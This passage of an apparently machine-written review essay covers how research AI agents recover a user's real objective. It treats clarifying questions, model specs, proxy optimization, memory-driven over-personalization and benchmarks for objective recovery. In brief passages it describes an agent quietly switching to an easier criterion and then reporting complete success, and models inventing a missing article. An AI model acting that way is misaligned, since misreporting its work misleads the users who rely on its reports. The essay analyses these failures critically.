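Planning was the best single stage for asking the user questions with both models, even though it allowed only one exchange and the research stage allowed three. Asking during planning produced about 90% of the gain from asking at every stage for Llama but only 44% for Gemini, so later questions were still worthwhile with Gemini. This fits the way early mistakes spread through a run. It suggests confirming the objective before the first search and returning to the user only if the findings raise a new choice.

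More interruptions didn't reliably bring more improvement. Grok 4.1 Fast gained 7.97 points from about one exchange per task, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 6.43 from more than three. Feedback can also be expensive for the developer, raising the cost of a report from Claude Sonnet 4.5 from $0.99 to $2.22.

The simulated user answered from the same report that the researchers used for scoring, which favors agents that ask questions, though its answers were mostly general preferences with little copied text. When two people answered Gemini's questions instead on ten tasks, the score rose from 71.25 to 76.76, compared with 78.42 for the simulated user. That is about three-quarters of the simulated user's gain, which is encouraging, but the test was very small. The reports that got worse after feedback are also hard to interpret, because two runs of the same agent would differ somewhat anyway.

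In IDRBench the agent decides when to talk, whereas *InterDeepResearch* (Pan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) leaves that choice to the user. Pan, Jiang and colleagues first observed eight frequent users of research agents, one of whom complained that when the agent went off course, they could only "watch helplessly". Their system, released in March 2026, shows each search and note as it happens, in a chat-style log and a diagram of which steps depend on which. The user can press "Stop" at any point, quote something the agent has found, and give new instructions without losing the work so far. They can also select a claim and have the system trace it to its source.

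The paper describes a recruiter who wants an agent to find the LinkedIn profiles of Chinese founders in one batch of companies at Y Combinator, a startup investor. She sees that the agent is finding companies haphazardly, stops it, and tells it to look for a complete list first. Later she notices a string of "file not found" errors, checks the list, and finds that the agent has been looking up companies that don't exist. She stops it again and tells it to follow the list in order.

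In this example, both of her corrections change the method and leave her objective the same. Both depend on her watching closely enough to spot the problem. Steering would also help with a wrong objective, but only if the display shows that objective.

Fifteen frequent users tried the system on one of the researchers' tasks and then on a task of their own. They gave it an average of 4.80 out of 5 for showing what the agent was doing and 4.40 for flexible steering. Some also wanted to edit or delete information the agent had already collected. They compared the system only with their memories of other products, so the ratings are evidence that they liked being able to intervene, but not that their reports were better.

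### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and both documents cover the difference between what people say and what they want. Anthropic's is *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which the company revised on October 29, 2026. It introduced the revision in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes the changes.

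| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Literal wording | Read a request "neither too literally nor too liberally" | Go beyond the specific instructions and understand what people intend |
| Underlying goals | Pay attention to the deeper objectives behind a request | Help people pursue what matters to them |
| Assumptions | Don't assume too much about what the user "really" wants, and ask if the request is genuinely ambiguous | Use conversations, memories and other context to understand intentions and preferences |
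| Autonomy | Voice concerns, but respect the user's right to decide matters within their own life | Strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves |

Askell and colleagues give examples of interpreting a request too literally and too liberally. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, so giving only one could be too literal. Someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want new arguments, so rewriting the content would be too liberal.

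They also separate the immediate request from the user's final goals and from "background desiderata", the unstated standards an answer should meet. If a user asks Claude to fix one bug, Claude should point out any others it notices, because the user presumably wants the whole program to work, but it needn't fix them. If the user wants a fix that Claude disagrees with, Claude can object but should then try to do it the user's way.

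For the car question, this suggests a reply like the one above, in which the agent names car A, mentions that car B costs less overall, and leaves the decision to the user. The agent would be reading the question too liberally if it replaced it with one about cost and reported only car B. A background standard might be that the car should be reasonably safe, which the user could easily forget to mention.

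The two companies emphasize different protections against misreading. Askell and colleagues warn against overinterpreting people, and they list unnecessary clarifying questions on simple tasks among the ways a model can be annoying. OpenAI's revision adds a subsection, "consider context carefully", on the evidence a model should use. It also sets out an order of authority in which OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. Anthropic similarly ranks itself, the businesses that build on its models, and users.

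Neither approach gives a research agent a simple rule for when to seek approval. Anthropic generally prefers judgment to fixed rules, so it leaves the model to decide what counts as genuine ambiguity. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes many of OpenAI's new examples because their answers are obvious, so they help little in difficult cases. He also considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

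These documents also describe aims, which models don't always meet, as Askell and colleagues acknowledge about Claude. OpenAI says that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it is exploring new ways to train them, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news article based on Reuters reporting.

### Carrying the objective through the run

The user's approval of the restated objective helps little if the agent then goes back to searching with the words of the original question. This is a risk because Wen and colleagues, as well as Sharma and Suchdev, found signs that some agents make little use of stated preferences while searching.

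The first safeguard is to keep the objective in the agent's context. Long runs produce more text than a model can handle well, so agents have to discard or shorten some of it. InterDeepResearch replaces most old material with pointers to the full text but keeps the user's messages intact from one stage to the next. An agent should also keep an approved objective intact and include it in the instructions for every later step. *DRACULA* (2026), which studies the actions users want research agents to take, spreads its personalized suggestions evenly over finding material, organizing it, and writing the answer.

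The agent should take its search terms from the criterion. If the objective is the lowest net cost over 50,000 miles, the agent needs prices, fuel consumption, repair costs and resale values, so it should run at least one search for each. A search for "most fuel-efficient used car under $15,000" covers only the literal question. Before starting, the agent can check that every part of the criterion has a search, and that each search is relevant to the criterion, a constraint or the literal question.

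The same test works for *evidence*. A fact belongs in the report if it could change an option's score or show that the option breaks a constraint. For a car, that includes the repair record but not the number of cup holders. The agent should also include anything that casts doubt on the objective itself, such as a terrible crash rating for the cheapest car. If a page it is already reading contains facts that would matter under the next most likely objective, it can save those too. Noting a car's emissions rating takes almost no extra time, and it might let the agent re-rank the cars without another run if the user corrects the objective.

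The *comparison table* should rank options by the approved criterion and show how the agent calculated each option's value. Miles per gallon can appear as the answer to the literal question, but not as a separate factor in the ranking. If the user approved two objectives, each needs its own column or row so the user can see what they would give up.

The objective also provides a *stopping rule*: the agent can stop when more research is unlikely to change its recommendation. The same test applies when it decides whether a question is worth asking. Suppose its sources put car A's resale value between $6,500 and $7,500, and the other figures are fairly certain. Even at $7,500, car A would cost $500 more than car B, so a better estimate wouldn't change the advice. If the range reached $8,500, car A could turn out to be $500 cheaper, and the agent should keep looking.

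The agent also has to consider cars it hasn't found yet. If the last few dozen listings all came out well above $13,000, another page probably won't produce a better car. But if a new listing has just become the best so far, it is too early to stop. A report on the literal question could have ended much sooner, since it would have needed only one column of fuel economy figures.

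## When the restated objective is wrong

An agent that bases its searches, comparison table and stopping rule on a restated objective will carry any mistake in that objective into all three. The finished report can still look sound because its parts agree with each other.

### Solving the wrong problem precisely

Statisticians call a false alarm an error of the first kind and a missed effect an error of the second kind. In *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind*, Mitroff and Featheringham (1974) add a third error, the chance of having solved the wrong problem.

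A report on the car question can make this error without containing a false sentence. Suppose the user wants to spend less on driving and the report recommends car A. It cites an official test for the 50 mpg and a dealer's page for the $14,500 price, and both sources support the claims. Checking each claim against its source wouldn't reveal the error, because that check doesn't involve the user's reasons for asking. Good sources may even make the error more harmful, since a reader who finds every citation accurate has more reason to trust the recommendation.

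Specialists are prone to restating the objective wrongly because they tend to see the problems they know how to solve. *Problem Defining and the Consulting Process* gives the example of an industrial engineer who might blame an organization's troubles on the flow of work materials, while other consultants would each find a problem in their own field. A research agent can make a similar mistake when it fills gaps with assumptions learned in training.

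### Which part is wrong

The repair depends on which part of the objective is wrong.

| Part | The agent's mistake | How it shows in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | It serves an aim the user doesn't have | The user agrees with the facts but has no use for the conclusion |
| Criterion | It measures the right goal badly | The winner does very well on the measure and strangely badly elsewhere |
| Constraint | It drops a condition or invents one | The user can't use the winner, or an obvious option is missing |
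| Weights | It trades the right objectives at the wrong rate | A small change in one weight reverses the ranking |
| Whose objective | It uses the wrong person's preferences | The advice suits the person typing, but someone else has to live with it |

An agent can get the goal wrong by replacing a task it can't do with one it can. Hao, Yu and You (2025), in *Beyond Facts*, asked language models to judge how well a response answered a query, using an article as evidence, but left out one of the three texts. Models often carried on as if nothing was missing and instead judged how well the response summarized the article.

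An agent can also mistake a means for the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses a simple model to show how small a mistaken reward can be and still keep an agent from the goal. Suppose reaching the goal earns 1,000 points but can happen only once every 100 steps, for an average of 10 points per step. If the designer also awards 50 points, a twentieth as much, for each step spent at an intermediate stage, the agent earns the most by staying there and never reaching the goal.

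A restated objective can have the wrong *criterion*. In *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents*, Du, Yu and colleagues (2025) had an agent design a process for separating butanol from water, with product purity as its only criterion. The agent achieved full separation but included equipment that did nothing to improve it, because the criterion did not include cost.

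Hao and colleagues give an example of a dropped *constraint*. Asked for three explorers from Spain who had sailed around the world, GPT-4o named Ferdinand Magellan, who was born in Portugal. (Magellan also died before completing the voyage.)

An agent may also notice a constraint and work around it. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) describes a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee and is at a market with just enough credit for coffee from the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later. It treated a stored preference as a requirement and the user's limited credit as something to work around.

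In the car example, wrong *weights* can change the recommendation. Car A is better for someone who would pay more than about $2.33 to avoid burning a gallon of gasoline, so an agent that guesses $3 and one that guesses $2 will recommend different cars from the same facts.

When the user is acting for somebody else, the objective may not be the user's own. *HabitusMem* (2026), a paper on memory for AI agents, points out that a gift chosen for a friend reveals little about the user's own taste. Conversely, a user's love of sports cars is a poor guide to what their mother should drive. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong et al., 2026) tested whether models leave a user's stored preferences out of messages to third parties when they should. Even leading models often applied preferences where they didn't belong, and the models that followed preferences most faithfully also misapplied them more.

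### Optimizing only some of what a person values

An objective can be correct as far as it goes and still leave things out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyze what happens when a robot optimizes an incomplete objective. They make four main assumptions:

- The person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each.
- Resources are limited, so beyond some point, raising one attribute means lowering another.
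- The person gives the robot a "proxy" objective that mentions only J of the attributes, where J is less than L.
- The robot keeps improving the proxy until it can go no further.

Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true utility is the sum of these four values, and limited resources keep the sum of their squares to at most 100. The designers leave diversity and well-being out of the proxy, partly because well-being is hard to measure.

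The table shows this example with invented starting values. The calculations assume that the system treats the two attributes in each pair equally and that no attribute can fall below zero.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimizing the proxy helps at first because the system has plenty of diversity and very little revenue. After the second row, further optimization lowers true utility. The last step raises the proxy by only 0.14 and lowers true utility by 1.86.

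Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. If some diversity were left, the robot could give up a little of it and use the freed resources to raise revenue, so it would not yet have settled.

A second theorem gives two conditions under which the person can end up arbitrarily badly off, whatever the proxy includes. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or unacceptable to the person. This is usually true when attributes have diminishing returns. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. In the table, the damage stops at 14.14 because nothing can go below zero.

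#### Three remedies

The first remedy is to forbid the robot from changing any attribute the proxy omits, so that any gain on the proxy is a real gain. But the robot must then protect a long list of things that nobody has written down. The rule can also be too strict. In the table, the system could not improve on the first row because diversity and well-being already take up nearly all the resources.

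The second remedy is for the person to check the robot regularly and change the proxy or switch the robot off. If the robot might destroy a lot of one attribute for a tiny gain in another, the only safe course is to switch it off immediately. If the robot never wastes resources, the person can instead put into the proxy the attributes that currently bring the most utility for the resources they use, and update the list as the world changes. In the table, these are revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5. No trade is worthwhile after that, and a person who stops the robot then gets a utility of 20, the highest possible. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with how often the person checks.

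Combining the two remedies gives the strongest guarantee. In each round, the robot may trade only between the attributes that bring the most and the least utility for their resources, keeping the rest unchanged. In theory, this leads to the best possible state. But the person must know how much they value every attribute at each point, which is difficult for someone buying a car.

#### What carries over to a report

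A research agent that only writes a report picks from cars that already exist. The loss can't be greater than that of choosing the worst car on its list, and the user still has to decide to buy it. The theorem about unlimited harm therefore doesn't apply.

A weaker version probably does. Among cars that cost $15,000, one with outstanding fuel economy is often worse in some other way, such as being smaller or having more miles on it, because a car that was good at everything would cost more. The more listings the agent searches for the best fuel economy, the more extreme the chosen car's fuel economy will be, and the worse the car may be in other ways. This depends on the attributes trading off against each other. If well-maintained cars are better on every measure, leaving one measure out does little harm.

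The model fits the agent's own effort more closely. A run allows a limited number of searches, so each search on fuel economy leaves one fewer for crash ratings. An agent that judges its work only by how well it covers fuel economy has no reason to research safety. The remedy of regular checks also applies here, since a user can look at early results and mention what is missing.

### Leaving out part of the request

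Hao and colleagues call it *intent hallucination* when a model omits part of a request or responds to something the request doesn't contain, even if the answer is entirely true. They built FaithQA, a benchmark of 20,068 queries, to measure this.

Some of the queries combine several requirements, such as naming three European explorers who sailed around the world before the 18th century and were not born in England or Portugal. Others refer to several texts, one of which the researchers removed. The correct response is to ask for the missing text or decline to answer.

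GPT-4o graded each answer by breaking the query into separate requirements and checking each one. The table shows how often seven models met every requirement on a sample of the queries.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Range for seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| List facts | 49% | 37% | 20–57% |
| Write a story | 38% | 34% | 8–38% |
| Write a poem | 40% | 60% | 7–60% |
| Judge a response, with a text missing | 9% | 29% | 7–29% |
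| Relate three articles, with one missing | 12% | 15% | 7–22% |
| Summarize three articles, with one missing | 6% | 9% | 4–11% |

These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. How the models failed is more useful. Some invented the missing article, and a few of these called it hypothetical before analyzing it. When asked for factual lists, models sometimes included an answer they admitted didn't fit the request, usually a famous one.

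Hao and colleagues conclude that models do worse as the number of requirements grows. On factual lists, scores fell from easy to hard queries in 16 of 21 comparisons and rose in the other five. They also checked whether the flawed answers were factually accurate, which would show how well a fact-checker could catch them, but the paper describes this measure in two incompatible ways, so its figures are hard to interpret.

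A research agent could use the same grading method on its own draft by listing every requirement in the question and checking the report against each. This would catch an omitted limit such as "under $15,000", but it wouldn't catch a wrong goal, because the question may not state the user's goal.

### When memory supplies the wrong objective

Memory can save the user from repeating themselves, but it also gives the agent more ways to misread a request. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) warns of a system that is asked about buying a car and lectures the user on preparing for an upcoming presentation, just because it knows their schedule.

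*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of over-personalization with 1,700 questions based on long conversations with 20 users. Some questions had nothing to do with the user, some invited the model to agree with a false statement, and some touched on the same interest repeatedly to see whether the answers became alike. Hu and colleagues ran six models without memory and with each of four memory systems. Adding memory lowered the overall score by 26.2% to 61.1%.

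Part of this drop is unavoidable, because a model with no memories can't bring them up at the wrong moment. But memory also made models less accurate, which is harder to excuse. GPT-4o mini's score for resisting false factual statements fell from 81.0 out of 100 without memory to between 37.8 and 44.4 with it.

The memory systems often retrieved notes unrelated to the question. The models then gave the notes more than twice as much attention as the question, adjusted for length. More elaborate memory systems tended to do more harm than simple retrieval, although one of them, MEMOS, was by far the best at recalling facts about the user in a separate test.

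Newer models have trouble with the subtler judgement of whether a stored preference applies in a given situation. Lu and colleagues wrote 1,227 pairs of situations in which the user makes the same request and has the same stored preference, but the preference should affect the answer in only one. The coffee drinker's request came from one of these pairs. In the other situation, the user had enough credit for hand-poured coffee.

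Eight models got both situations right in 23.6% to 66.4% of pairs when they chose from four prepared replies, but in only 3.6% to 18.3% when they wrote their own answers. In their written answers, they used the preference in both situations 71.0% to 92.0% of the time. GPT-6 Astra was among the best at writing answers, with 17.9% of pairs right, and a stricter instruction about when to apply preferences raised this to 26.8%.

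These scores may be too harsh for a research agent. Lu and colleagues excluded answers that gave one recommendation for each possible situation, but a report with a separate recommendation for each objective can be good. Also, a language model wrote the situations, and another graded the answers. Still, the results show that filtering memories by topic isn't enough. A filter that checked relevance approved the preference in both situations for 98.6% of pairs, because a taste in coffee, for example, is relevant to any question about coffee.

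Real users are less negative about memory, but not very enthusiastic. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to their own past ChatGPT questions, written with and without notes about the user. The table shows which answers they preferred under each of three instructions to the model.

| Instruction | Preferred memory | Preferred no memory | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
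| Use memory only if it clearly helps | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memory where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memory wherever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The result depended heavily on the model. With the middle instruction, people preferred Claude Opus 5's answers with memory by 48.1% to 36.5%, but preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's without it by 59.5% to 30.7%. The researchers also chose questions where memory had made a large difference, so people would probably notice less difference between the answers in everyday use. Automatic graders favored the answers with memory much more often than users did, so a developer who relies on these graders may add personalization that users don't want.

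A profile can also be wrong about the user. Balepur and colleagues found that 17.9% of the profile statements their participants disliked were overgeneralizations from a few of the user's papers. An agent could make the same mistake by concluding from one conversation about electric cars that the user is an environmentalist.

HabitusMem offers a partial remedy by storing beliefs about the user instead of a record of what they said. For instance, a user who has repeatedly rejected Penfolds wine might ask for a bottle without naming a brand. A search of past conversations would turn up Penfolds many times, whereas a stored belief would show that the user doesn't want it. A research agent should also include any remembered preference it relies on in the restated objective, so the user can remove it.

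### Users who have no settled objective

A restated objective can fail to match what the user wanted, but sometimes the user has no definite preference to match. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews evidence that people often form their preferences while answering questions about them, especially when a choice is complex or unfamiliar.

The best-known evidence comes from gambling. In one study, held in a Las Vegas casino, people considered pairs of bets such as these:

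- **Safe bet:** 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips, and 1 in 12 of losing 24.
- **Long shot:** 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips, and 10 in 12 of losing 5.

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average. People chose each about equally often, but when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% asked more for the long shot. Among those who had chosen the safe bet, 87% still asked more for the long shot.

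The same thing happens with public policy. In another study, 67% of people chose a road safety program that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programs with one figure missing and filled in a value that would make the two equally good. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the program that saved more lives. Slovic's explanation is that people who choose look for a good reason and rely on whatever matters most, while people who name a figure think harder about the trade-off.

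An agent that asks about cost and emissions could run into this problem. A user might choose car A over car B because cutting emissions feels like the better reason, which implies that avoiding a gallon is worth at least $2.33 to them. If the agent instead asked how much extra they would pay to burn 429 fewer gallons, they might say $300, or about 70 cents a gallon, which favors car B. Slovic describes a similar conflict between cleaner air and a better computer, in which 41% of people chose the cleaner air but put a higher price on the computer.

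Not all preferences are this unstable. Economists eventually eliminated the reversals between bets in markets where people repeated the task, saw their results and paid heavily for inconsistency. Someone who buys a car every ten years gets no such practice. Even simple preferences can shift within days. When ten participants in the memory study repeated their comparisons three days later, they preferred the same answer as before in 51 of 75 cases. Carelessness may explain some of the changes, but no agent could have predicted both sets of choices.

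For a user like this, the restated objective is partly the agent's own work. Slovic quotes an earlier paper's advice that people who elicit values should act as architects building a defensible answer, not archaeologists digging one up. The agent can ask about an important trade-off in two ways. If the answers conflict but lead to the same car, the conflict doesn't matter. Otherwise, the agent should show the user the conflict and let them settle it, instead of recording whichever answer came first.

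### The objection that restating is paternalistic

A user who asks for the most fuel-efficient car may resent a system that decides they must want something else. The evidence on constructed preferences makes this objection more serious. If people form their objectives while discussing them, an agent can lead a user toward the objective it proposed and then take their agreement as proof that it had guessed correctly.

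Slovic discusses a similar worry that the philosopher Douglas MacLean raised about doctors. Doctors try to respect patients' autonomy by giving them information and letting them decide. But if the way a doctor describes the options helps create the patient's preference, the doctor is still influencing the decision. MacLean concludes that doctors should exert this influence consciously and without dominating the patient.

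One reply is that a literal answer also assumes an objective. An agent that recommends car A on fuel economy alone assumes that nothing else would change the user's choice. Leaving out resale value also influences the decision, because a user who never learns that car B costs less overall can't choose it for that reason.

This reply shows that an agent can't avoid making assumptions, but not that all assumptions are equally legitimate. The user chose the words "fuel-efficient", and the agent chose "lowest net cost". If the agent's choice turns out badly, the user is left with someone else's mistake rather than their own. The reply is also weak when the question isn't part of a decision. For example, if someone asks what mileage a particular car gets, the agent should just tell them.

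The objection is therefore strongest against a report that replaces the question without saying so, and much weaker against one that answers the question as asked, notes what else might matter and makes its assumption easy to reject.

### Recovering from a wrong objective

The agent can check for the signs in the table above before it delivers a report, and it can look for other signs during the run. If many reviews of cheap used cars discuss crash safety and the objective doesn't mention it, the reviewers may be considering something the user would care about too. After the report, a user who asks the same question in different words, or asks only about something the report barely covers, probably didn't get what they wanted.

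Asking the user again may not help, since quality dropped after Qwen's clarifier asked questions. The agent can make its mistakes easier to fix by keeping a second objective open. When expected losses are as close as $700 for car A and $900 for car B, it should save the facts that support car B and note what would change its choice, such as a remark from the user about money.

A research agent can also argue against its own reading of the objective. *Dialectical Decision Theory* proposes setting opposing views of a problem against each other to reduce errors of the third kind (solving the wrong problem). For the car question, one pass could make the best case that the user wants to save money, and another could use the same evidence to make the best case that they want to reduce emissions. This advice comes from management theory, and none of these sources tests it on research agents.

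#### Revising the objective after seeing results

Some omissions become obvious only when an agent sees what its objective leads to. Du and colleagues built SAGA, the Scientific Autonomous Goal-evolving Agent, around this idea. A scientist gives it a broad goal, such as designing a safe and effective antibiotic, and it repeats four steps:

1. A *planner* proposes objectives that a computer can measure.
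2. An *implementer* writes code to score candidates on each objective.
3. An *optimizer* searches for the candidates with the highest scores.
4. An *analyzer* examines the results and reports what is wrong with them, and the planner uses this to revise the objectives.

Scientists can take part to different degrees. In "co-pilot" mode, they review both the analysis and the new objectives. In "semi-pilot" mode, they comment only on the analysis, and in "autopilot" mode the system works alone.

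In the antibiotic task, a version of the system that couldn't revise its objectives found molecules with high predicted activity against bacteria but poor scores for resembling a usable drug. The full system's analyzer detected a trade-off between the two scores and found that many of the top molecules contained chemical groups the body breaks down quickly. The planner added an objective for stability in the body, and the next candidates were more balanced.

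Du and colleagues then made 28 of the molecules. Four of them stopped more than 80% of bacterial growth at the highest dose when combined with a substance that makes bacteria easier to penetrate, and one of the four also did little harm to human cells. In a separate task, three of 24 small antibody-like proteins bound to their target. These results are encouraging for early drug discovery, but the lab tests covered only SAGA's own designs, so the evidence that revising the objectives helped comes from computer scores.

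SAGA also depends on objectives that a computer can check. In the chemical process task, its designs were sensitive to the weights it chose, and some of their scores varied more when people were less involved. A research agent can't compute whether a user will be happy with a car, so it needs a person at the analysis step more than SAGA does.

Semi-pilot mode is a good model for a research agent. Suppose the agent ranks cars by net cost, puts a new car, car C, on top at $12,200, and then notices that it has a terrible crash rating. Adding a minimum rating would rule out car C and leave car B on top at $13,000. The agent can show the user both cars and explain that car B is safer but costs $800 more. The user may not have thought to mention safety, but can now say whether the difference is worth $800.

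Revising the objective after seeing results is also risky. An agent that struggles to find repair costs might switch its criterion to fuel economy, which is easier to look up, and then report complete success. SAGA has some protection against this because the scientist's broad goal stays the same while the measurable objectives change. Similarly, a research agent can adjust a criterion or propose a new constraint as it learns more, provided it tells the user what it changed and why, but it should ask before changing the goal.

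## Testing whether the objective was recovered

When an agent revises its objective partway through a run, it may move closer to what the user wants or further away, and the report can look equally good either way. Evaluators therefore need to test the objective separately from the writing, facts and citations.

An overall score can mislead a buyer who wants to know which agent better serves its users' goals, because it also counts other valuable qualities, such as citations. *Towards Personalized Deep Research* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) averaged three scores out of 10: how well a report suited the user, how good it was as research, and how well its sources supported it. MiroFlow, an open-source agent, scored 6.65 for suiting the user, compared with 5.12 for Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro Deep Research. But Gemini scored higher overall, with 6.58 to MiroFlow's 5.78, mainly because it cited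 sources for about 93% of its factual claims, while MiroFlow did so for about 4%.

Checking that a report stays on topic doesn't show whether it recovered the objective either, because two reports can focus on the same priority but measure it differently, as in the comparison of Microsoft and Alphabet. Sharma and Suchdev therefore suggest that evaluators record the criteria behind each comparison and repeat the prompt to see whether the criteria change.

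### Several objectives can lead to the same choice

Suppose a user wants to spend less on driving, and the agent correctly recommends car B. The agent could have chosen it for the lowest net cost or just the lowest purchase price. It could also have weighed cost against emissions, if it valued avoiding a gallon of gasoline at less than $2.33. Economists call it an identification problem when the evidence fits several explanations and can't show which one is true.

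A tester can tell these objectives apart by changing the options until each objective favors a different one. If car B's resale value were $3,000 instead of $4,500, its net cost would rise to $14,500. An agent minimizing net cost would then switch to car A, whose net cost is $14,000, while one minimizing price would stay with car B.

The tester could also go back to the original figures and add a 45-mpg car with a net cost of $13,300. This car costs $300 more than car B and burns about 317 fewer gallons, so avoiding each gallon costs about 94 cents. An agent that thinks the user would pay $2 to avoid a gallon should choose the new car, and one that thinks the user would pay nothing should stay with car B.

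Some differences between objective functions don't matter. Scoring every car out of 100 instead of out of 1 leaves the ranking unchanged, so the tester can ignore which scale the agent used. But two objectives that rank today's listings the same way may rank tomorrow's differently, just as the robot's reward function worked until the robot came across lava.

### Scoring by the value of the best solution

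Sadeghi, Smith and Del Rey Fernández (2026), in *SAILOR*, tested recovery on optimization problems, such as finding the cheapest production plan. They took complete problems and replaced important numbers with vague phrases such as "a certain rate". The SAILOR system turns the vague description into a program and records which numbers it had to guess. It then asks a simulated user about those numbers, corrects the program and solves it again.

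They score the result by comparing the best achievable value, such as the lowest cost, in the recovered problem and the true one:

error = |z\*(recovered) − z\*(true)| ÷ max(|z\*(true)|, 1)

Here z\* is the best achievable value, and the "max" avoids dividing by a number close to zero. If the true lowest cost is $13,000 and the recovered problem gives $13,650, the error is 5%. An answer counts as exact if the error is below 0.01%. The table shows the share of exact answers on 1,723 problems from seven collections.

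| Collection | Without questions | With questions | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL4LP | 16.3% | 87.6% | 1.4 |
| EasyLP | 34.2% | 79.8% | 1.5 |
| NL4OPT | 13.2% | 78.1% | 1.4 |
| ReSocratic | 13.1% | 77.9% | 1.8 |
| IndustryOR | 15.0% | 64.3% | 2.4 |
| ComplexOR | 5.6% | 50.0% | 1.9 |
| ComplexLP | 5.7% | 27.0% | 5.7 |

Sadeghi and colleagues warn that a matching value is "not a guarantee that the intended optimizer has been recovered". The optimizer is the solution that achieves the best value, which for a car buyer is the car to choose. Suppose an agent overestimates car A's resale value at $8,000 and car B's repairs at $4,500. It calculates a net cost of $13,000 for car A and $14,000 for car B, so it recommends car A. The true lowest cost is also $13,000, but for car B, so the error in the value is zero even though the agent recommended the wrong car.

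An agent can also get each car's value wrong and still pick the right car, for example if it leaves out the same $500 insurance cost for every car.

A tester who knows the user's true objective can avoid both problems by using it to score the recommended option. Car A really costs $14,000, so the user loses $1,000. A loss of zero would still leave the identification problem, because the agent may have chosen the right car for the wrong reason. Sadeghi and colleagues recommend that future studies measure the numbers, the objective value, the constraints and the decision separately.

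The results also depend heavily on the model that writes the program. When the researchers replaced it with GPT-4o mini, exact answers on IndustryOR fell from 64.3% to 9.5%. Questions about numbers can't repair a program that has the wrong structure. The researchers also chose which numbers to hide using much the same measures of importance that SAILOR uses to choose its questions, which may inflate its scores. The test hides only numbers, so it doesn't cover a user who asks for the cheapest production plan but needs to stop losing customers.

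### Scoring the fit to a profile

Liang and colleagues' benchmark, PDR-Bench, tests whether a report suits a particular person. Twenty-five volunteers filled in profiles covering topics such as work, family, health, finances and preferences, then chose tasks relevant to them from a set of 50. After a committee reviewed the choices, each task had five users, making 250 user-task pairs. The main experiment used 150 of them.

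For each pair of task and profile, a language model assigns weights to four qualities: serving the user's goals, suiting their knowledge and interests, presenting the material in a way that suits them, and being practical. It also writes detailed criteria for each quality. GPT-5 then scores the report on every criterion, and the personalization score is the weighted average.

The weight on goals can be small. In the paper's illustration it is 0.16, less than half the weight on presentation. With those weights, a report that scored zero for serving the user's goals and full marks for everything else would still get 8.4 out of 10. The volunteers didn't set the weights, so the grader has to reconstruct the user's objective from the profile and can make the same mistakes as the agent.

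Liang and colleagues ran ten agents with no information about the user, with notes and conversations that annotators had written in the user's character, and with the profile itself. These are the personalization scores for the six research agents. (The other four were general models with search tools.)

| Agent | No information | Notes and conversations | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAgents | 6.17 | 6.53 | 6.78 |
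| MiroFlow | 5.82 | 6.07 | 6.65 |
| O3 Deep Research | 5.13 | 5.48 | 5.46 |
| DeerFlow | 5.11 | 5.02 | 5.38 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro Deep Research | 4.57 | 4.70 | 5.12 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 3.58 | 4.19 | 4.58 |

Adding a user profile raised the scores of all ten agents, by 0.27 to 1.00 points. But OAgents scored 6.17 with no information about the user, higher than eight of the other nine agents scored with a full profile. A high score may therefore just mean that the agent writes reports most people would find useful. The gain from adding the profile is better evidence that an agent took the user into account.

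Notes and conversations are closer to what an agent would have in practice. They raised the scores of eight agents and slightly lowered those of two, although the paper describes the improvement as consistent across all systems.

The grader, GPT-5, is another weak point. On 15 queries, it agreed with human experts only 43% of the time about which of two reports was better on a given criterion, or whether they were equal. Its scores differed from theirs by an average of 1.40 points, more than any agent gained from a profile. Random errors would mostly cancel out over 150 reports, but a consistent preference for a certain kind of report wouldn't.

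### Changing one fact about the user

A paired test gives an agent the same question from two users whose situations differ in one respect. If the difference should change the advice and the agent recommends the same thing to both, it has failed at least one of them.

*What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds a test of this kind, DRaligned, from PDR-Bench tasks. In one task, a student asks for a two-week backpacking itinerary in Southeast Asia, including places to stay and safety advice. The task has two versions, which are identical except that one ends "Also, I am male" and the other "Also, I am female". The researchers used only facts that could change which plan would suit the user.

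A language model then reads each report without knowing which prompt produced it, and judges whether the main advice fits the man, the woman, both or neither. It does this twice, with the two descriptions in the opposite order the second time, and the researchers discard the label if the answers disagree. For each pair, they calculate

d = (s(man's report) − s(woman's report)) ÷ 2

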